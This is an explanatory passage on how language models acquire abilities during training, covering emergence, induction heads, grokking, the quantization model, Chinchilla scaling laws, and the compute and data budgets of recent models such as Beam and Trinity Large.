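Liu and colleagues found further signs of structure inside the models. For each task, they extracted a list of numbers representing it within the network. They then hid the learning curve of one composite task and predicted it from the curves of tasks with similar representations. The predictions explained between 68 and 84 per cent of the variation in accuracy over training, depending on the model. In one seven-billion-parameter model, the predictions were almost perfect for translating French into capitalised English but explained only about half the variation in the opposite direction. Predictions from simple tasks alone had larger errors, so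 a composite task's learning curve depends on more than the curves of its parts.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that when a model acquires an ability varies with its random starting weights, and that larger models acquire abilities earlier and more often. The common order is therefore a tendency across many tasks, and a particular training run may not follow it.

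### Can developers change the order?

In the linear network, the order depends on the strengths of the patterns, which depend on the data. If a developer changed the data so that the weak pattern in the table had a strength of 4, the network would learn both patterns together.

In real models, even a large change in the mixture of training data may only moderately alter the order in which a model acquires its abilities. Two of the models that Liu and colleagues tested, Amber and Crystal, come from the same project and have seven billion parameters each. Amber was trained mainly on natural language and Crystal's data leaned towards code, but the orders in which they acquired their abilities still had a correlation of .87.

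Developers can also present the same data in a chosen order, as a school does. According to *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), this has had mixed results, whereas people and other animals almost always benefit from a well-chosen order. One possible reason is that a network given mixed data already learns general language first, so imposing an order adds little.

A more promising approach is to start with material other than ordinary language. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a small transformer on formal derivations, which are chains of logical steps written in symbols. For instance, the model had to produce "Q or P" from "if G then Q", "if F then P" and "G or F". A program generated these exercises from 247 rules of logic. After 2.5 billion tokens, Cheng and colleagues discarded the parts of the network tied to the logical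 symbols, kept the rest of the weights, and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of English.

They tested it on 17 of the tasks that Liu and colleagues had written. The model trained first on derivations reached an average accuracy of 80 per cent after 36 billion fewer tokens of English than a model that started from random weights. The difference was still more than 33 billion tokens when the derivations were counted. The final averages were 87.4 per cent for the model trained on derivations and 77.3 per cent for the other. Training first on strings of matching brackets and similar patterns gave 80.3 per cent, while exercises such as sorting gave 76.8, slightly worse than no preparation. The benefit therefore came from something about the derivations, rather than from early training of any kind.

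At the end of training, the two models had almost the same loss on English, about 2.40 with the derivations and 2.41 without, so the overall loss barely reflected the ten-point difference in their average scores on these tasks.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues used one model size, with 254 million parameters, and ran the full training once for each condition. Their comparison requires the model without derivations to have reached 80 per cent at some point, but it finished at 77.3, so the averages apparently fluctuate by a few points. They also kept only tasks on which at least one of their models reached 80 per cent, which makes the average difference larger because it leaves out the tasks that every model failed. The experiment is better evidence that early data can speed up learning than that it can change the order in which skills are learned.

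*Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) reports that the best training order was music, then poetry, then prose, and that the best amount of music depended on model size. Music contains no vocabulary or grammar, so any benefit from it must come from more general structure, such as repetition and rhythm.

The early data can also affect how a network organises its abilities. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, researchers trained transformers on several tasks, then disabled or swapped parts of the networks to see which parts each task used. The networks handled the tasks through a common pathway when each had an equal share of the training, but developed separate circuits when the shares were unequal. This separation makes it easier for later training to change one ability without disturbing another.

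## Why do some abilities appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly?

A language model's loss falls smoothly for most of its training, and also from one model size to the next. But some abilities stay near zero for a long time and then appear within a short stretch of training, or are missing from every small model and appear only in a large one. Researchers call both patterns emergence, and since 2022 they have argued about how much of it is real.

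*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collects dozens of examples from plots of test scores against training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. One test combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Scores stayed close to zero for OpenAI's GPT-3 models until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and for Google's LaMDA models until about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, models trained with up to about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

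### All-or-nothing scores

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of these jumps come from how answers are scored. An arithmetic answer usually counts as correct only if every token in it is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. When *p* rises from 0.8 to 0.95, that probability rises from about 11 to 60 per cent.

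| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the score for complete answers barely moves at first and then climbs steeply. A test with few questions makes the climb look even more abrupt. If each answer is ten tokens long, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 would score zero on a hundred-question test about nine times in ten, so it would seem to have no ability at all. Multiple-choice scoring has a similar effect. On a question with two options, the score jumps from 0 to 1 when the probability of the right option rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

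Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The scores for complete answers jumped with model size, but when the researchers counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models scored above chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that had supplied many of the reported jumps. More than 92 per cent of the claimed cases there used one of two all-or-nothing scores, though this figure would be more informative if we knew how often BIG-Bench uses those scores overall. In a more direct check, the LaMDA models' jumps on multiple-choice questions disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer.

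Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were already assigning higher probabilities to the correct answers while their test scores stayed near chance. But they thought scoring could explain only part of the effect.

Changing the score does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar set of questions in Chinese, and measured accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. All three began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level.

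Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under one score and rises smoothly under another. The jump from 11 to 60 per cent matters to somebody who needs a working program, however smoothly *p* has risen, because a program with one wrong token may not run. But a developer who had been tracking *p* could have predicted the jump.

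### Induction heads

Schaeffer and colleagues had only four sizes of GPT-3 to compare. With checkpoints saved during training, researchers can follow one network as it learns and examine its parts. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues did this with 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) and found an abrupt change visible in the loss itself.

The change concerns in-context learning, in which a model learns a pattern from its input text without updating its weights. Suppose a novel has mentioned the Dursleys, and the model reads the name as the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". When "D" and "urs" appear again, the model can predict "leys" by copying what followed them last time, even if the name never appeared in its training data.

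Two attention heads in different layers do this together. The first adds a record of the previous token to each position, so the position of "leys" shows that "urs" came before it. When the current token is "urs", the second, called an induction head, attends to the earlier position whose record matches. That position holds "leys", so the head raises the probability that "leys" comes next.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 before the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had reached about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. At a difference of 0.4, the probability a model gives the right token is typically about one and a half times as high late in a passage as early on. Induction heads formed over the same period, and the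 overall loss briefly fell faster, leaving a visible bump in its curve. The loss depends on the exact probability given to every token, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot have caused the bump.

Some predictions got worse during the window. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter". The models became worse at predicting "Potter" because they now predicted that the earlier pattern would repeat.

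To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. Ordinary one-layer transformers cannot form these heads, and they never showed the jump. When the researchers let each head mix in information from the previous token, one-layer models could form induction heads, and they showed the jump too. Deeper models showed it earlier in training than they had without the change. Removing the induction heads from small models that consisted only of attention layers eliminated almost all their in-context learning. For large models the evidence is only correlational, and it rests on as few as 15 checkpoints per model.

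The abruptness may arise because neither head is much use without the other, much as each weight in the two-weight model depended on the other to learn quickly. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* and found that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the text's length, so text twice as long would need about four times as much training.

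A cruder method can lower the loss before an ability forms. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small transformer whose loss suddenly dropped to near zero as its induction heads formed. Before the drop, heads in the first layer had been lowering the loss through their direct connection to the output. By the end of training, cutting that connection reduced accuracy only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent.

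### Grokking

Another kind of jump appears only on examples that a network has not trained on. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on arithmetic-like operations and tested them on cases held back from training. Some networks fitted all their training examples while still scoring at chance on the held-back cases, then answered those cases perfectly after much more training. The fewer training examples a network had, the longer this took.

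Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer to find out what happened during the delay, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The transformer had learned modular addition, which is clock arithmetic, on a clock with 113 hours. It used a method based on rotation.

An ordinary clock shows how the method works. On a 12-hour clock, 9 corresponds to a turn of 270 degrees and 5 to a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, a full circle plus 60, so the hand points to 2. The wrapping round takes care of itself. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines two angles with identities such as:

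cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring answers are about 3 degrees apart and hard to distinguish, so the network uses several rotations at different frequencies. Two answers that nearly coincide at one frequency are far apart at another, and only the right answer matches at every frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar method in two-layer networks as a majority vote.

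Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They defined two measures of progress. The restricted loss is the loss when only the frequencies used by the finished network are kept, so it falls as the network develops the rotation method. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, so it shows how well the network can still answer from memory.

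These measures reveal three phases. The network first memorises its training examples. It then gradually builds the rotation method, but the memorised solution still interferes with its answers to new cases. In the last phase, called cleanup, weight decay removes the memorised solution. Weight decay is a common rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so whatever is no longer needed to keep the loss low disappears. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, the sharp improvement on new cases comes during cleanup, after the parts responsible for it have formed.

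So accuracy jumped at the end of a gradual process. But nobody could have calculated the restricted loss during the run, because it depends on knowing which frequencies the finished network will use.

Grokking also depends on the training setup. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced it to the overall size of the weights. They produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. In grokking, a network first memorises its examples, which requires seeing them many times, whereas language models see much of their text only once or a few times. Still, hidden progress can occur without memorisation. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports networks that saw each example once and at first performed badly on both training and test examples. Useful features built up inside them with little visible effect until the networks suddenly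 mastered the whole task.

### Chance and attention

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani and colleagues looked for abrupt changes in ordinary language models. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each size. Each run had a different random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights.

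They tested four simple abilities. In the copying task, the model saw a string followed by the same string without its last token, and had to supply that token. The second task was to finish a word that had appeared earlier, and the third was to continue a numbered list. The fourth, called indirect object identification, was to work out that if John and Mary are together and John gives something away, Mary is probably the one who receives it. They counted an ability as present when the model's most likely next token was the right one.

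All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to copy, but some smaller models never did. The timing varied widely with the random seed, and larger models tended to learn earlier. In a typical run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so the jump does not depend on an all-or-nothing score. However, the checkpoints were 1,000 steps (roughly 2 billion tokens) apart, so a change that looks instantaneous could have taken that long.

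Baherwani and colleagues then compared the last checkpoint before a jump with the first one after it. They gave the later checkpoint the test prompt and recorded each head's attention pattern, meaning how strongly each position draws on the earlier ones. They copied these patterns into the earlier checkpoint, one head at a time, and selected the 16 that raised the probability of the right answer most. Copying all 16 together gave the earlier checkpoint most of the ability. The earlier network could already do most of the processing the task required, but its heads did not yet draw on the right positions.

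In the copying task, one of the selected heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, and the model needed both. The heads were selected for a single prompt, though. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of 16 heads for different copying prompts overlapped by about 23 per cent on average, against about 5 per cent expected by chance. The abilities also appeared at different times for different prompts of the same kind, so an average over many prompts would rise more smoothly than the result for any one of them.

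Artificial tasks show why attention patterns can be hard to learn. In one, a transformer was given 16 bits and had to produce 16 more, each depending on whether an odd number of three particular input bits were on. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply each time the network learned which three bits determined one of the outputs. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged the attention towards the right bits from the start, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

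The network learned the task easily when each output depended on one or all of the 16 bits, but struggled when it depended on about half. The number of possible patterns probably explains much of the difficulty, since there are 16 ways to choose one bit, 12,870 ways to choose eight and one way to choose all 16. In a second task, a simple local pattern became harder to learn as the sequence grew, until the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the same nudge, it began to improve after about 100 steps.

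Adding attention heads lowered the loss on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, which would help explain why larger models acquire abilities sooner. The difficulty also depends on the architecture. MLP-Mixer, a network that learns fixed connections between positions, learned the first task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the second. All the Pythia models in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, and the abilities were simple, so the same bottleneck may not explain how a large model learns to prove theorems.

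Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 random seeds for each model size to see how often training succeeded. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly could not. The groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a measure based on the loss.

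Part of this result was a true threshold. One-layer models added numbers of the trained lengths perfectly but never added longer ones correctly, however wide the researchers made them. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. Above the threshold, the share of successful runs rose gradually with size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives another example of a threshold, a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers.

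A developer who trains only one model at each size could mistake a steady rise in the chance of success for a sudden jump. Suppose the chance is 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent at four increasing sizes. About one time in three, the two smaller models will fail and the two larger ones will succeed, which looks like a threshold between the second and third sizes.

Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They made 80 versions of it, each with different random weights in the last attention layer and the output layer, then trained each version further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most versions scored near zero, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10 per cent, they split into one group near zero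 and another at or above the guessing level. Above 20 per cent, all 80 scored around or above that level. A model three times as large did so consistently with the 10 per cent mixture. The models had largely learned to answer in the right format, since the questions also require knowledge that the short training could not fully restore.

Models can also differ in how they solve the same task. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder one based on word order. On sentences where the two rules gave different answers, most three-layer models were right about 70 per cent of the time. Most six-layer models were always right, but some were always wrong because they had learned the word-order rule.

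The training losses of the 80 language models formed a single smooth cluster, even though their MMLU results split into two.

### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so when one ability appears suddenly, the loss may change too little to notice. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a model learns separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a given skill or lacks it, and it learns the skills in order, starting with the one it needs most often.

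Suppose that each prediction requires one skill, and that the frequency with which the *k*-th skill is needed follows a power law:

*p*ₖ = *C* / *k*ᵃ⁺¹

Here *a* is a positive number and *C* is a constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. The loss on a prediction is *b* if the model lacks the necessary skill and a lower value, *c*, if it has it. A model that has learned the first *n* skills then has an average loss of:

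loss = *c* + (*b* − *c*) × (*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …)

The sum in the second bracket is the share of predictions that need a missing skill. For large *n*, it is close to the area under the curve *C*/*x*ᵃ⁺¹ from *n* onwards, which calculus gives as *C*/(*a* *n*ᵃ). Therefore:

loss − *c* ≈ (*b* − *c*) × (*C*/*a*) × *n*⁻ᵃ

The part of the loss that the model can still remove falls as *n*⁻ᵃ, a smooth power law, even though each skill arrives all at once. With *a* = 1, the numbers are:

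| Skills learned | Predictions that need a missing skill | Predictions the next skill would improve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 15% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.00006% |

Learning the second skill would noticeably lower the loss, while learning the 1,001st would improve fewer than one prediction in a million. Even so, the model would go from failing to succeeding at the tasks that need that later skill.

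This also yields scaling laws. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model with ten times as many parameters can hold ten times as many skills, and the removable loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −*a*. For six of the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured *a* as 0.083. At that value, ten times as many skills would reduce the removable loss by only 17 per cent, and halving it would take about 4,200 times as many.

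The theory extends to training time if the number of steps needed to learn a skill is proportional to 1/*p*ₖ, much as learning time in the linear network was roughly proportional to 1/*s*. With *a* = 1, the tenth skill would then take 100 times as many steps to learn as the first.

Michaud and colleagues tested the model on 500 artificial subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, a network had to decide whether an odd number of bits were on among three particular bits out of 100. The loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, and the total loss followed a smooth power law close to the predicted one.

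The evidence from real language supports the theory less strongly. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. The theory can explain this if most predictions draw on many skills. The researchers also grouped tokens whose losses had similar slopes with respect to the weights, assuming that a model uses the same skill to predict them. One group contained tokens that continued numerical sequences. The group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08, and the measurement was uncertain by at least 0.2.

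They think the theory's riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in separate units. A smooth process might explain language models more simply. The theory also treats skills as independent, although some presumably build on others, as the experiments on the order of acquisition suggest. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps.

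### Forecasting a particular ability

When the scoring creates a jump, developers can forecast it by tracking a finer measure. They can record the probability of each correct token in small models, extrapolate it to a larger model and convert the result into a success rate. But the conversion magnifies errors. If the forecast for each token is 0.95 and the true value is 0.97, the success rate on a ten-token answer will be 74 per cent instead of the forecast 60 per cent. On a hundred-token answer, it will be about eight times the forecast.

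When the network itself changes abruptly, extrapolation may not reveal the change until it has happened. The loss thresholds found on MMLU and C-Eval help somewhat, because a developer can expect a new model to acquire an ability at about the same loss as earlier models did. This works only for abilities that some model already has.

Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting when a model will learn a skill by estimating how often that skill would help to predict the training text. In their theory, if a model learned one skill by step 10,000, it would learn another needed a tenth as often by about step 100,000. An ability that depends on several skills would appear only once the model had learned the rarest of them. To use this method, a developer would have to know which skills an ability requires and how to recognise them in trillions of tokens.

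Chance also limits forecasts, so Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting both the probability that a run will acquire an ability and how well a successful run will perform. Estimating that probability directly takes many runs, which would be too expensive for the largest models. They also cite a 2024 study by Snell and others in which models acquired some abilities at a smaller scale after additional training on the task. In such cases the small models may have had the capacity all along but seen too few examples.

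Predictions that an ability won't appear can also be wrong. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. According to Wei and colleagues, Google's PaLM later scored above chance without any such change, using 540 billion parameters and about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3.

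## How much data and computation does learning take?

Single abilities are hard to forecast, but the loss itself is easier. A developer can train a series of small models, measure their losses and extend the trend to a larger model that nobody has trained yet. The best-known formula for this scaling law is:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. Researchers set the other five numbers by fitting the formula to their results. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. *E* stays the same because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no model, however large, can reliably predict the word that follows "My favourite colour is".

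### The 2022 constants and their correction

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published this formula in 2022, after training more than 400 models. Their main conclusion was that a developer with more computation available should increase weights and tokens in the same proportion. They then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. Two of their methods supported that ratio, but the constants they fitted to the formula implied about 70 tokens per weight.

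In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found out why by recovering 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart and fitting the formula again.

| | *E* | *A* | *a* | *B* | *b* | Best tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | about 70 |
| 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | about 20 |

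Fitting the constants is itself a small optimisation problem. In 2022 the optimiser stopped too early because the researchers averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The same mistake made the results look far too precise. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that error margins as narrow as the published ones would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their own constants are also uncertain, with a standard error for *B* of more than half its value.

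### A worked example

The first step in calculating Chinchilla's loss with the 2024 constants is to raise its 70 billion weights to the power 0.3478, which gives about 5,915. Raising its 1.4 trillion training tokens to the power 0.3658 gives about 27,737.

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/5,915 + 2,085.43/27,737 = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.974

If the size of the model stays the same and the data grows tenfold at a time, only the last term changes.

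| Training tokens | Data term | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.0752 | 1.974 | |
| 14 trillion | 0.0324 | 1.931 | 0.043 |
| 140 trillion | 0.0140 | 1.913 | 0.018 |
| 1,400 trillion | 0.0060 | 1.905 | 0.008 |

Each row takes ten times as much computation as the one above and lowers the loss by less than half as much. Even with unlimited data, a model of this size could not reach a loss below 1.899. The developer would do better to use the first tenfold increase in computation to train a model with about 3.2 times as many weights on about 3.2 times as many tokens. The predicted loss would then be 1.921 instead of 1.931.

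The formula also shows where the ratio of 20 tokens per weight comes from. Adding 1 per cent to Chinchilla's weights would lower its loss by about 0.00028, and so would adding 1 per cent to its tokens. Both changes increase the computation needed for training by 1 per cent, so neither is a better use of it. With the 2022 constants, the formula gives a reduction of 0.00041 for the extra tokens and only 0.00029 for the extra weights, which made adding data look like a better use of computation.

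### Why a small fall in loss can matter

The loss falls by only about 2 per cent, from 1.974 to 1.931, because most of it is *E*, which no training can remove. The part above *E* falls by more than a quarter, from 0.157 to 0.114.

Because the loss is an average of logarithms, a fall of 0.043 also means the model typically gives the right token a probability about 4 per cent higher than before. These gains multiply, so a passage of 100 tokens becomes about 72 times as probable.

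The improvement can also be uneven. If all of it fell on one token in every hundred, the probability of the right answer on those tokens could rise from 1 per cent to 72 per cent. If those tokens were the results of calculations in a text, the model would have gone from almost never getting them right to usually getting them right.

### What a training run costs

A rule of thumb gives the computation needed for training:

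training compute ≈ 6*ND*

When a model reads a token, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Backpropagation adds about four more operations per weight, because it computes slopes for the signals passing between layers as well as for the weights. Training therefore takes about six operations per weight per token. This estimate leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing each position with earlier ones in the attention layers. For Chinchilla, it gives a total of about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

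Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Most layers of such a model contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Because the model doesn't use the other experts for that token, *N* in the rule should count only the active weights, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) defines it.

Beam, a model that the company Reflection released with weights anyone may download, has 501.3 billion weights. It chooses 8 of 256 experts in each of these layers, so only 23.4 billion weights are active for any one token. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it trained on 23.8 trillion tokens:

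6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all the weights would have made the answer 21 times too high. Pretraining took just under four weeks on 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, or at most 4.1 million chip-hours. In the steady part of the run, the model's calculations used 21 per cent of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity, partly because chips also spend time moving numbers around and waiting for one another.

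A smaller company, Arcee AI, trained a comparable model called Trinity Large. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's size and training data, and Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* gives how long training took.

| | Beam | Trinity Large |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 501 billion | 400 billion |
| Active weights | 23.4 billion | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 23.8 trillion | 17 trillion |
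| Training compute (6*ND*) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chips | 6,144 | 2,048 |
| Length of pretraining | under 4 weeks | 33 days |
| Chip-hours | up to 4.1 million | 1.6 million |

Arcee AI puts the total cost of its effort at $20 million, including salaries, data and storage. That covers four models over six months, so pretraining Trinity Large alone cost less.

Sirovatka and colleagues report that each step used about 101 million tokens at first and 134 million after the run had passed 4.9 trillion tokens. We can estimate from these batch sizes that the run took roughly 139,000 steps, one after another, at an average of about 20 seconds each.

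A run of this size would be impractical without thousands of chips. The Romanian project *Neurograf v1* (2026) pretrained five models with 160 million to 6 billion weights on just four chips. The five runs took 59 days of computing and used about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP in total. At that rate, Beam's pretraining would have taken about 60 years.

### Far beyond 20 tokens per weight

Beam trained on about 1,000 tokens per active weight and Trinity Large on about 1,300. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 12 billion active weights trained on 25 trillion tokens, or about 2,100 per active weight. Active weights may not be the right ones to count here, because Hoffmann and colleagues worked with models that use every weight for every token. But the ratios still exceed 20 when all the weights are counted, at about 47 for Beam, 43 for Trinity Large and 207 for Nemotron.

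The main reason is that a ratio of 20 minimises only the computation used in training, and running the model takes computation too. By the 2024 constants, a model with half of Chinchilla's weights could reach the same loss with 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training would take 30 per cent more computation, but the smaller model would then need only half as much for each token it read or wrote, saving about 70 billion operations per token. After 2.5 trillion tokens of use, the savings would equal the extra computation used in training.

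The best ratio of tokens to weights also depends on the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and others in which the best ratio had fewer tokens per weight when the data was of higher quality. All the constants apply to one particular training method, and methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

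### How far ahead the formula can forecast

In the worked example, increasing the training data from 14 to 140 trillion tokens lowered the loss by 0.018. Two forecasts of the loss that are only 0.018 apart can therefore lead to estimates of the data needed to reach a target loss that differ tenfold.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured this problem on four published sets of training runs, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered. For each set they fitted the formula in the standard way, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They extended all the resulting curves to 300 times the computation of the largest run. The computation needed to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 in one set and as much as 146 in another.

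Some of that spread arises because the standard fitting method often misses the best constants, but better fitting would not remove all of it. On an artificial set of runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits that were both within 1 per cent of the best possible and still differed by a factor of about 75.

Forecasts can work well when they cover a smaller increase in computation. Before training Beam, Reflection trained a series of test models with between 300 million and 6 billion active weights, and Beam's loss matched the prediction. The number of tokens rose in proportion to the weights, so Beam needed about 15 times as much computation as the largest test model, a much smaller increase than 300 times.

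Reflection's design has a drawback for anyone who wants to change the ratio of tokens to weights. When the two always rise together, the results cannot separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) argues that the training runs used to fit a scaling law should cover a range of ratios.

Developers also use these curves to judge changes to training methods. If a new method lowers the loss of a test model, they can calculate how much computation the old method would have needed to reach the same loss. Reflection treated a difference of less than 5 per cent as noise.

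### Is there enough text?

The formula assumes that a developer can always find more text, but *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes computation growing faster than the supply of high-quality data.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, Reflection started with 245 billion web pages for Beam's training data. Removing exact duplicates left 97 billion documents, which the team then filtered by quality and subject. The final mixture, including code and scientific material, had 13.7 trillion different tokens. Pretraining used 23.8 trillion, so the model trained on each token 1.7 times on average.

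The shortage affected only some kinds of text. Reflection wanted more code and more scientific and technical material than it had, so it trained the model on the code about 2.3 times and on the scientific and technical material 2.1 times. It used only part of its web text in languages other than English.

The amount of good text available depends partly on how developers select it. Reflection found that a standard set of web filters would have discarded 80 to 88 per cent of the technical web text in its mixture, about 1.8 trillion tokens. Those filters keep pages with the features of ordinary prose, which pages full of equations or code often lack.

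### Reading the same text again

As *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, the original formula counts a token the same whether the model is training on it for the first time or the tenth. In practice, each repetition helps less than the one before. On the first pass, the model learns patterns that also help with other texts. On later passes, more of the improvement comes from memorising the particular wording, which does not help with new texts.

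Researchers therefore replace the raw number of tokens with an effective number that levels off as the text is repeated. If each pass over a text were worth four-fifths of the one before, to use an invented figure, four passes would be worth about three times as much as one. No number of passes would be worth more than five times as much.

The real rate of decline varies. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reports experiments in which models with 14 million to 600 million weights were trained on repeated or paraphrased text. The value of an extra token depended on the size of the model, the ratio of tokens to weights and how much repeated or paraphrased text the model had already been trained on. Computation became a poorer substitute for fresh data as models grew. If this trend continues, the largest models will benefit least from such text, but they are hundreds of times larger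 than any tested.

Repetition can also mislead a developer who tests data on small models. A small model needs fewer tokens, so its training may include a scarce, excellent source only once, while the full-sized model's training will repeat it many times. The test then makes the source look more useful than it will be. Reflection corrected for this by shrinking the data for each test model until the number of passes matched the final run.

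### Synthetic text

Another option is to have models write new training text. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a mixture of 20 trillion, of which more than 8 trillion were synthetic. The company DatologyAI made about 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens by having a model rephrase high-quality web pages. The model turned the pages into questions and answers, rewrote them in the style of a lesson, or reorganised them to pack in more information. Similar methods produced about a trillion tokens in languages other than English and 800 billion tokens of code.

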